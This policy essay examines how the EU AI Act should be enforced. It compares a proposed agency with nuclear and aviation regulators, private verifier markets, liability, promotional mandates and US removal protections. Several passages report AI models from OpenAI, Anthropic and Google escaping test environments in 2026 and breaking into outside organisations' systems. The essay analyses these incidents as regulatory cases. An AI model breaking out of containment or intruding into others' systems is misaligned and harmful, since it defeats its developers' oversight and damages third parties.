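Zenner and Koomen answer Mariniello's timing objection by arguing that the parts of the Act the agency they propose would enforce will be two years old by the 2028–2034 budget period. That is roughly right for model providers' duties, which began in August 2025, but at the start of 2028 the Commission will have had the power to enforce those duties for only 17 months.

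Mariniello is concerned with whether legislators will still need to rewrite the law, and the passage of time alone does not settle that. A better reply might use his own reasoning about the DSA, which he considers ready for an agency because its broad text can stay the same while guidance changes. The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk work similarly. The Act requires developers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, codes of practice supply much of the detail, and the Commission can adjust the compute threshold without a new law. An agency could cope if future changes mostly take this form, but if they require new categories of duty, for example for models that companies use only internally, the Commission will need its experts close by. Zenner and Koomen would leave some policy staff at the Commission and have the agency publish regular assessments of emerging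 risks, which would reduce the loss of expertise but not eliminate it.

Supporters of a new agency also think it would face much stronger opposition if it were proposed outside the seven-yearly budget negotiations. The 2028 and 2029 reviews will both come after the next budget period has begun. Supporters therefore want a complete proposal ready before the reviews are finished, so that the Commission does not have to produce a hasty and narrower one afterwards. But legislators would then be committing themselves to an agency before seeing the evaluation meant to establish whether they need one.

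Legislators could avoid this by creating an agency for the DSA first, as Mariniello recommends, and deciding after the 2029 review whether to add AI. The agency would by then have offices, managers and experience of investigating large technology companies, so adding AI should take less time than setting up a new one. Until then, though, the Commission would still make decisions about frontier AI companies and face the political pressure that prompted the proposals.

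## The case that a nuclear- or aviation-style regulator is the wrong model for AI

Mariniello and the supporters of an agency disagree about which public body should enforce the AI Act, but they all want it to be a specialised one. Other critics doubt that a specialised body is the right choice. They think the NRC and the FAA are poor models because a reactor or an airliner has one purpose and fairly well-understood ways of failing, while people use the same AI model to draft contracts, read X-rays and look for flaws in software. Some of these critics would rely on each industry's existing regulators. Others fear that a licensing regulator would end up protecting the largest developers, or want private verifiers, courts or a public testing institute to handle most of the oversight. These arguments do not depend on one another.

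### Leaving AI to existing regulators

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argue against creating an AI "superregulator". They point out that at least eight US federal agencies already have some authority over AI, so a new agency would have to divide the work with all of them. It would know less than those agencies about medicine, finance or employment, and it might hire away their few AI specialists.

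Their best example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approved its first AI medical device in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024. AI products often change after approval, so the FDA has begun to approve plans for limited future updates along with the devices themselves. The manufacturer can then make those updates without applying again. Guha and colleagues doubt that the same approach would suit frontier models, which have no single use.

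This generality makes it hard to write a safety standard for the model itself. A crash test imitates real car accidents, but nobody knows all the uses of a general-purpose model when its developer finishes training it. An agency that tried to cover every use would need the expertise of all the other regulators. One that regulated only the model might have to enforce vague principles, such as fairness or robustness, that experts measure in conflicting ways. Critics therefore expect a single AI agency to be either too broad or ineffective.

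Sometimes the best safeguard may lie outside AI regulation. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students pointers on making a pandemic virus, and Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that inspecting the laboratories that make DNA to order might prevent more harm than regulating the chatbots. The comparison with Wikipedia is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the case for inspecting laboratories does not depend on it. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* also favours existing law, and proposes starting with the rules that make listed companies disclose important risks to investors. Those rules would miss unlisted developers and dangers that threaten the public more than the share price.

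The main weakness of relying on sector regulators is that they usually see a model only after someone has built it into a product in their field. The OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, so no medical or financial regulator would have had reason to examine them beforehand. A dangerous flaw in one model can also spread to hundreds of products, and having one team test the model costs less than having every sector regulator try.

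The EU already divides the work roughly along these lines. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, and the Commission supervises the models. An agency that took over only the Commission's work on models would not be the superregulator that Guha and colleagues warn against. Their objection applies more to Zenner and Koomen's plan, because the agency it proposes would enforce much more than the AI Act.

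### Licensing and the largest developers

The NRC and the FAA decide which reactors and aircraft designs may be used. Guha and colleagues doubt that a government could do this well for AI. It would need specialists to write the criteria, judge applications and detect violations, yet fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs take government jobs. The regulator would probably have to ask the leading developers which tests matter and how to interpret the results, and those companies could then steer the criteria towards their existing practices.

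Guha and colleagues also consider licensing especially prone to capture. They cite research finding that US states are more likely to require licences for health professions when doctors' groups lobby. Large AI developers have also asked for licensing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed it to the US Senate in 2023.

Compliance costs could keep smaller competitors out even if the regulator were honest. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over a huge business, while a start-up or a university cannot. Guha and colleagues compare this with the pharmaceutical industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers all research and development, so it does not isolate the cost of licensing.

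Licensing would also delay new models. In 2018 the FDA took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. The regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence, and a company might have to wait for permission to fix a security flaw.

*Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a blog essay, calls a general requirement of prior approval "massively onerous". It credits openly released models with most of the recent progress in AI safety, and argues that regulation should favour new entrants because spreading power over AI among more developers seems safer. The US government has also rejected licensing, at least officially. According to a 2026 paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, a presidential order of June 2026 lets developers share models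 with federal evaluators voluntarily and rules out any reading of it as authorising mandatory licensing.

These objections are strongest against the licensing proposals of 2023. They are weaker against the AI Act and Zenner and Koomen's agency, neither of which involves a licence. Most start-ups and universities also fall below the Act's compute threshold, so its most demanding duties do not apply to them. Smaller developers will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper, but the Commission can raise it.

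The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. Even a regulator without licensing power, such as the AI Office, has to understand the models it supervises. Its mistakes can do less damage to competition, because a model it does not understand can stay on the market while the regulator investigates. But it may discover a dangerous ability only after millions of people have access to it.

### How a regulatory market would work

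*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes letting private companies do the technical part of regulation. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such a system would regulate. They first published the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and a law journal published the current version in 2026.

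They argue that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Governments therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, whose members then settle political questions, such as what counts as unfair discrimination, without answering to voters. In a regulatory market, the government would decide what regulation must achieve, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving it. It would work in five steps:

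1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence. The government grants one only if it is satisfied that the applicant's methods work.
3. The law requires every company in the field to hire a licensed private regulator. The company chooses which one, pays its fees and can switch to a competitor.
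4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it, using powers that the government has authorised.
5. The government audits the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the private regulator's licence.

AI companies pay the private regulators, and the government pays to oversee those regulators. Private regulators should compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because each has to achieve the outcome the government has set. They could also operate internationally. A developer might hire a regulator licensed by both the EU and Japan to avoid two separate sets of inspections, while each government kept the right to reject methods it did not trust.

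Hadfield and Clark apply this to the risk that someone could use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed "red team", a group that attacks the model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would license the teams, at first under the general principle that a team's work must justify "high confidence" that attackers could not get significant help from the model. The panel would review licensed teams often and replace the principle with more precise measures as the science improved.

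The example also shows that the idea is weakest where a government cannot wait for results before judging private regulators. It can compare regulators of car safety by counting accidents, but judging red teams the same way would mean waiting for biological attacks. It would instead have to assess the quality of their tests, which takes much the same expertise as doing the testing. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need more technical staff of their own.

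They also warn that a field with only two or three developers could not support a competitive market of private regulators. They imagine a government overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies, but frontier AI is much more concentrated, and Zenner and Koomen count 10–14 companies in this area. If five private regulators split these companies evenly, each would have two or three clients and could lose a third or half of its business by angering one.

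### The conflict of interest in private verification

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their mortgage-backed securities and could switch agencies if they expected a poor rating. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark cite this as a warning, along with the FAA's underfunded oversight of Boeing's self-certification before the 737 MAX crashes. They blame the rating failure partly on a lack of formal government oversight and on the agencies' protection from liability for errors.

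Companies have influenced audits of their own AI products. According to Guha and colleagues, HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined. It let outsiders read the report only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Pymetrics, another hiring software company, framed the questions for its own "neutral" audit and then lobbied for the New York City law that required such audits.

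Changing who pays auditors would help. Guha and colleagues cite a randomised trial in India in which auditors of polluting firms reported more truthfully when their pay did not come from the firms they inspected. They recommend that AI companies pay auditors through a common fund, and that the law restrict auditors from selling other services to the same clients. Hadfield and Clark's market lacks this protection because developers choose and pay their own regulators. A government could assign regulators to developers, but that would remove much of the competition that is supposed to drive innovation.

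Someone would also have to check the auditors. Guha and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to set standards for company auditors and inspect their work. Research suggests its inspections have improved audits, although the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. In the EU, ESMA likewise supervises credit rating agencies directly. Private verification would therefore change a public agency's work, but the EU would still need such an agency and would still have to decide how independent it should be.

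### New laws on independent verifiers

American legislators have begun to adopt parts of this idea, mostly in weaker forms than Hadfield and Clark's. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a paper from Fathom, which campaigns for such laws, proposes "independent verification organisations" that would check whether AI companies meet goals set by a government. Certification would be a voluntary seal of approval, so a developer that expected to fail could decline to apply.

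Fathom (2026) reported that Virginia's law of April 2026 only orders a study of this approach, and that Connecticut's legislature later passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme. Illinois went much further in July with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

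California passed two laws in September 2026. One sets criteria for designating verification organisations. The other creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit whether AI companies' internal controls comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a state audit regime before national and international standards were ready.

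A federal proposal comes closer to a regulatory market. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democratic member of Congress published a discussion draft under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, would license private verifiers to monitor frontier models for catastrophic risk. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, a verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could take the developer to court. The verifiers could not punish anyone, so the plan would still depend on public officials being willing to sue.

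### Liability and insurance

Courts could do more of a regulator's job if the law made developers pay for the damage their models cause, because developers would then have a financial reason to prevent it. If the law also required insurance, insurers would want to inspect developers before setting premiums, and could charge more for careless testing. Neither courts nor insurers would need to decide in advance how every model should work.

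Liability backed by insurance suits frequent, moderate losses, which give insurers enough data to set a price. A rare catastrophe could cost more than the developer and its insurer own, so the threat of paying for it would deter the developer less than it should. Victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. Guha and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in discrimination cases, where people who sue over a hiring algorithm struggle to examine it because the company can treat it as a trade secret. Liability would therefore work better alongside a regulator that can demand the developer's records.

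### Public or private testing

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at how other high-risk industries divide inspections between governments and private auditors. They chose nine cases, mainly in the United States:

- the certification of civil aircraft;
- the authorisation of radio devices;
- cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids (three cases);
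- large online platforms;
- company accounts;
- the monitoring of financial securities;
- the approval of medical software.

They scored each case for "criticality", which combines how uncertain and severe the risks were, how expensive it was to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information was. The scores relied on rough proxies, such as official risk registers for severity and security classifications for sensitivity. They also measured how concentrated each market was, then compared the results with how far public bodies designed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it.

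Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality was high and the market was concentrated. In aviation, they were heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and the public body only supervised them. Stein and colleagues used rough measures and nine cases, which can show a pattern but not its cause. They also did not measure whether the audits worked, so the study does not show which division of work between public bodies and private auditors makes people safer.

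They use this pattern to divide the testing of advanced AI. Private auditors could check a developer's management and security, and run standard tests that need only the model's answers. Public bodies should be directly involved in the most critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internal workings, because the results might reveal how to misuse the model. Frontier AI does resemble nuclear power and aviation in that the risks are uncertain and potentially severe, outsiders find them expensive to check, and a few companies dominate the market.

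A public body that tests AI models does not need the power to punish developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, evaluates models but does not enforce rules. Developers may be more open with testers who cannot fine them, but they can also refuse access or limit what the testers see. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend guaranteed access for public bodies, and suggest that governments consider linking test results to enforcement.

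The EU could combine the two without changing the AI Act, because the Commission can already appoint independent experts. But Stein and colleagues estimate that the testing might require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU, many times the number in the AI Office's evaluation unit.

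## How broad the mandate should be, and whether it may include promoting the industry

Proposals for a European agency differ greatly on how broad its mandate should be. Mariniello would start with online platforms alone, while Zenner and Koomen would include most of the EU's digital laws. Nuclear and aviation regulators have also faced the question of whether the officials who police an industry should help it grow.

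### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, when the government had a monopoly on nuclear technology and used it mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build reactors. It directed the AEC both to "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC found it difficult to make reactors safe without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the new industry.

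In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) safety advisers reported that they did not yet know enough to be confident in the design of a reactor planned near Detroit. The AEC wanted private companies to build such reactors, so it granted a construction permit anyway and kept the report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the advisory committee into law and requiring it to publish its reports.

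In 1961 the AEC tried to separate the two jobs internally by putting its regulatory staff under a director who reported straight to the commissioners, but the same five commissioners were still responsible for both promotion and safety. Congress later found, in *Public Law 93-438* (U.S. Congress, 1974), that separating licensing and regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The promotional work went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

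### The ADVANCE Act and Executive Order 14300

The separation is still law, but since 2024 Congress and the President have both pushed the NRC back towards helping the industry. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 with support from both parties, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Axios' *What ADVANCE means for nuclear* (2024) called this perhaps the bill's biggest and most controversial change.

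Congress had considered going further. An early draft would have added "improve the general welfare" to the NRC's statutory mission, which might have allowed the agency to count cheap or clean electricity in a reactor's favour when judging safety. The final law dropped that phrase and required the new mission statement to remain consistent with the 1974 split. Ezell, Gamin and colleagues (2024), NRC lawyers advising its commissioners, concluded from this history in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act* that the NRC remained a "non-promotional" regulator. In their view, weighing a wider range of social costs and benefits in safety findings would exceed the NRC's legal authority.

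The commissioners nevertheless chose an ambitious wording. According to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*, the NRC's stated mission was to license and regulate nuclear materials to provide "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of the public, and is now to protect the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the NRC as still a non-promotional safety regulator, with a sharper focus on speed. The NRC's page *About the ADVANCE Act* promises that safety and security "will always come first".

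President Trump went beyond the statute in Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). He quoted the ADVANCE Act and concluded that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". He also told the NRC to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits when issuing licences. This is hard to reconcile with the advice the NRC's lawyers gave seven months earlier, although the order applies only so far as the law allows.

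The order sets a target of 400 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2050, four times the 2024 level, and tells the NRC to change how it works:

- It must decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months, and on extending the life of an existing one within a year. Caps on the hourly fees it charges applicants will enforce these deadlines.
- It must reorganise to speed up licensing and cut staff, although the teams that license new reactors may grow.
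- It must reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the body Congress protected in 1957, to the minimum the law requires.
- It must create a faster route for reactor designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense has tested and shown to work safely, and may not re-examine risks those departments have already addressed.

In practice, the fast route partly undoes the split between promoting and regulating nuclear power. The Department of Energy inherited the AEC's job of developing nuclear power, and its tests would replace some of the independent regulator's review.

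### The rewriting of the NRC's rules

The order also requires a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules, with final versions due by November 2026. In a September 2026 letter, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the two subcommittees that draft the NRC's budget, put the total at 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). One proposal on reactor licensing is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026).

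The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. American rules have long assumed that any dose does harm in proportion to its size. Operators must therefore keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is below the legal limit. In his order, Trump rejects this model as scientifically unsound and objects that it makes plants guard against doses lower than those that occur in nature. The US National Academies supported the model in a major 2006 review, so the order departs from an established scientific position, although some radiation specialists share Trump's doubts.

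In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement with fixed dose thresholds. Under the proposal, employers could in some cases average a worker's dose over several years, so lower doses in some years could offset a high dose in another. Operators could also apply for higher public dose limits in certain circumstances. Kaptur and Murray asked the NRC for the scientific basis of these changes, any formal dissent by its staff, and the conditions under which it would restore a requirement it had removed.

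Some supporters of nuclear power have concerns too. In its September *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance welcomed many of the changes but asked for "guardrails" to keep the public adequately protected. It also asked the NRC to publish its staff's recommendations and the commissioners' votes. The NRC had proposed eight rules in two months, which left outsiders little time to work out how they would affect one another.

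In June 2026, Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, said the NRC agreed with the administration about speeding up licensing but was not compromising on safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he told an energy conference (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). A regulator can respond to national needs and still refuse an unsafe design. But the President had dismissed an NRC commissioner a year earlier, before Nieh joined the commission, which makes it harder to tell whether the NRC agrees with the administration or is obeying it.

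It is too early to know whether the new rules will make reactors less safe. Serious accidents are rare, so even a real increase in risk might not show up for decades. The NRC's history does show that a regulator's priorities can change greatly while the law still separates promotion from regulation.

### Promotion and safety in aviation

Congress also gave the FAA two jobs at first. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 directed its head both to regulate safety and to "encourage and foster the development of civil aeronautics". On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Investigators found that a maintenance contractor had sent oxygen generators as cargo without making them safe. They criticised the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold, a rule it had considered a few years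 earlier and rejected as too expensive for the benefit.

Five months after the crash, Congress amended the law under the heading "Elimination of dual mandate". It removed the development of air commerce from the list of aims the FAA pursues when it regulates, and made safety and security the highest priorities. But the amendment did not fully eliminate the dual mandate, because the law still requires the FAA's head to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. The legislators wrote in their report that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, and wanted to address a public perception that promotion conflicted with safety.

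The old mandate may have had little to do with the crash. A regulator concerned only with safety might also have rejected an expensive rule, because American agencies routinely weigh costs against benefits. The new mandate also did not prevent the oversight failures that preceded the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

EU legislators ranked EASA's aims more clearly. The 2018 regulation that governs the agency makes a high and uniform level of civil aviation safety the "principal objective" and lists other aims below it, including the competitiveness of Europe's aviation industry. The law therefore has an economic purpose, but EASA does not run programmes to develop or sell aircraft, and its officials know that safety comes first if it conflicts with another aim.

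### The AI Office's double role

The AI Office both regulates AI and promotes it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) requires it to investigate possible breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, develop ways to test those models and watch for unforeseen risks. The decision also assigns it to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems" and to contribute to Europe's competitiveness and economic growth. It calls these promotional duties "additional tasks" but has no rule for resolving conflicts between them and enforcement.

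The EU's AI Office both regulates AI and promotes its use. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. Two of them, "Regulation and Compliance" and "AI Safety", clearly do a regulator's work. The other four cover excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life sciences. The Office also helps carry out the Apply AI Strategy, which aims to get more European companies to use AI, and GenAI4EU, which supports new uses of generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and in government.

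Before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Office's scientific leadership has both regulatory and promotional duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a lead scientific adviser who will help with testing models and with "innovation and adoption". The founding decision also funds the Office's operations from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund that promotes digital technology.

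The AI Office only partly resembles the AEC, which promoted the same reactors that it licensed. The Office mostly promotes European AI, while the best-known developers of frontier models are American. Its promotional role gives it a reason to be lenient with a European developer such as Mistral, but less obviously with OpenAI or Anthropic. It might even tempt officials to be harder on the American companies.

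The promotional role could still help the American companies indirectly. Many European businesses build their products on American models. If the Office restricted one of those models, it would interrupt services that another part of the Office was encouraging businesses to adopt. To avoid this, officials might settle for a promise of better testing when the evidence justified stronger action. There is no public case of this so far.

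The Commission could reduce the conflict without creating an agency, by moving the four other units to a different department. The AEC's 1961 attempt suggests this would help only partly. Virkkunen's title is Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, so the same politician would probably still be responsible for building up European technology and for policing it. An agency that took over only enforcement would separate the two jobs more completely, as Congress did in 1974.

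### Whether a regulator with no stake in AI would obstruct it

The main objection to such a separation is that a regulator concerned only with safety may block useful technology. The public blames it for an accident it failed to prevent, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when it delays a product. Trump's order makes this case against the NRC. By its count, companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order also points out that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so the agency earns more from a slow review. The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* likewise describes the purpose of the ADVANCE Act as advancing the benefits of nuclear energy. The institute, an American research group that favours nuclear power,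 had earlier suggested that the NRC should count the pollution from a fossil-fuel plant that runs because a reactor did not get a licence.

The reactor numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The NRC opened in 1975, so it authorised some of the successful reactors. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected from the mid-1970s, construction costs rose, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 damaged public confidence. The NRC's demands after that accident added to the costs, but we can't tell from the order's figures how much of the decline the NRC caused. The complaint about hourly fees is more convincing because it identifies a specific incentive, which legislators could remove without giving the NRC a promotional role.

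This danger is smaller under the AI Act, which does not require a licence that a slow regulator could delay. An over-cautious AI regulator could still do harm by demanding pointless tests or withdrawing a useful model on weak evidence. Legislators could guard against that by setting deadlines and requiring the agency to explain why the benefits of an order justify its costs. The agency would then have to give weight to the value of AI, but would have no adoption targets of its own. The NRC's lawyers read the ADVANCE Act as setting a similar mandate. The AI Office's founding decision goes considerably further towards promoting the industry.

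### One product or all digital law

A mandate's breadth is a separate question from whether it includes promoting the industry. The NRC regulates one technology, and EASA regulates one industry. EASA's mandate began in 2002 with the design and maintenance of aircraft. EU legislators added airlines and pilots in 2008, airports and air traffic management in 2009, and most drones in 2018. Each addition involved the same aircraft, so EASA's engineers could build on what they knew.

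Zenner and Koomen's agency would be much broader from the start. It would enforce laws on competition, online content, data protection and AI, which have different aims and take different skills to enforce. Those aims can conflict. For example, the DMA might require a company to give competitors deeper access to its AI assistant, while the AI Act requires it to protect the underlying model from intruders. A single agency enforcing both laws would give the company one answer, whereas two agencies might give it contradictory orders, though outsiders could see the disagreement more easily.

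A broad agency would also have to choose which law to enforce most actively. A scandal on a social network produces immediate complaints from the public and politicians, while testing a model for an ability that no one has yet misused does not. Managers could easily move staff from testing models to handling scandals. Zenner and Koomen's staffing plan sets aside posts for AI models and data, but the agency could reassign them later. A budget reserved for model evaluation would prevent this.

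A narrower agency would avoid that competition for staff, and its performance would be easier to judge. But even an agency limited to general-purpose models would have a harder subject than EASA, because it would have to assess risks ranging from cyberattacks to biological weapons. On balance, EASA's history supports starting with models alone and adding other laws to the mandate once the agency has shown that it can regulate models well. The drawback is that the agency would be slower to help with cases such as Grok, which fall under several laws at once.

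### The AI Act's research exemption

The breadth of a mandate also depends on when oversight begins, and the older regulators' authority starts much earlier in development than the AI Act's seems to. A company needs the NRC's permission before it builds a reactor, even one meant for research. An aircraft manufacturer needs official permission before it flies a prototype. Regulators require this because a test can kill people long before there is anything to sell.

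The AI Act is a product law, so many of its duties depend on someone placing a product on the market or putting it into service. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits poorly when a model leaves its test environment against its developer's wishes.

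The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face was one of several such cases in 2026. Anthropic reported that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations, and Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. Earlier, in May, OpenAI models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not filed a report on that incident, as the AI Act required.

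The Commission told Soares that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The duty to notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold supports this reading, because it can apply during training. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

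By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the cases as an investigation into both companies. The Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to leading developers around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Virkkunen also met the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which held a special session on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

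Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considered it a stretch to argue that an agent's escape from a test counts as the developer putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing but could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so in the official's view the Office could act on that incident.

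The official's position is narrower than the one the Commission gave Soares. If the duties apply from the start of training, the Office can ask whether a developer's test environment is secure before a model escapes. If they apply only after an escape affects Europe, the Office has to wait for the damage, and its authority depends on who the victim is. A model that broke into a purely American company might fall outside the Act even though its developer had been just as careless. This may be why the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches had hit any EU organisations.

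As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which is closer to the Commission's broader reading. A company fined on that basis could ask the Court of Justice to decide how far the exemption extends.

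Even if the broad reading is accepted, the Office's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled will be of little use if the model is not on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out to Soares that a developer could say it had shut the model down and switched to another. He suggested that regulators specify which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's access to the internet until its developer has fixed the problem.

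Moving enforcement to an independent agency would not settle any of this, because the agency would apply the same Act with the same exemption. The companies' lawyers would also make the same arguments. Legislators would have to write the earlier starting point into the law, for example by attaching security and incident-reporting duties to any training run above the compute threshold, whether or not the developer plans to sell the model. The exemption would still protect research on smaller models.

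## Protection from removal in the United States

For most of the past century, the US Congress shielded regulators from political pressure mainly by limiting the President's power to dismiss them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not limit that power at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Court's reasoning appears to apply to most similar agencies, including the NRC.

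### The design of an American commission

Congress first used this kind of protection in 1887, for a commission that regulated the railways, and later copied it for dozens of other agencies. The usual design had four parts:

- Several members, often five, run the agency and decide by vote.
- Their fixed terms end in different years.
- No more than a bare majority of them may belong to the same party.
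- The President may dismiss a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

At the NRC, one of the five terms ends each summer. A president who took office in January with every seat filled could normally appoint only one commissioner a year, so appointing three of the five took until the third summer. Even then, at least two of the five had to come from outside the president's party. A commissioner who voted against the president's wishes kept the job until the term ended.

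The design slowed presidents down and made it hard for them to punish a particular decision, but they still had a good deal of influence. They choose the chair of many commissions and can pressure an agency through its budget, and the FTC's priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next.

The rest of the design depended on the limit on dismissals, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). If the President can dismiss members at will, a seven-year term can end in its first week. The President can also get around the limit on party seats by dismissing everyone from the other party. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats in March 2025, which left only Republicans. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), nothing now stops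 a president from leaving such seats empty.

### Humphrey's Executor and its narrowing

The US Constitution sets out how senior officials are appointed, but it mentions only one way to remove them, which is impeachment by Congress. In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. It added, much more broadly, that presidents must be able to remove the officials who carry out the law for them.

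In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who was two years into a seven-year term. Roosevelt did not accuse him of any of the faults listed in the law. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In 1935 the Court ruled unanimously for the executor in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

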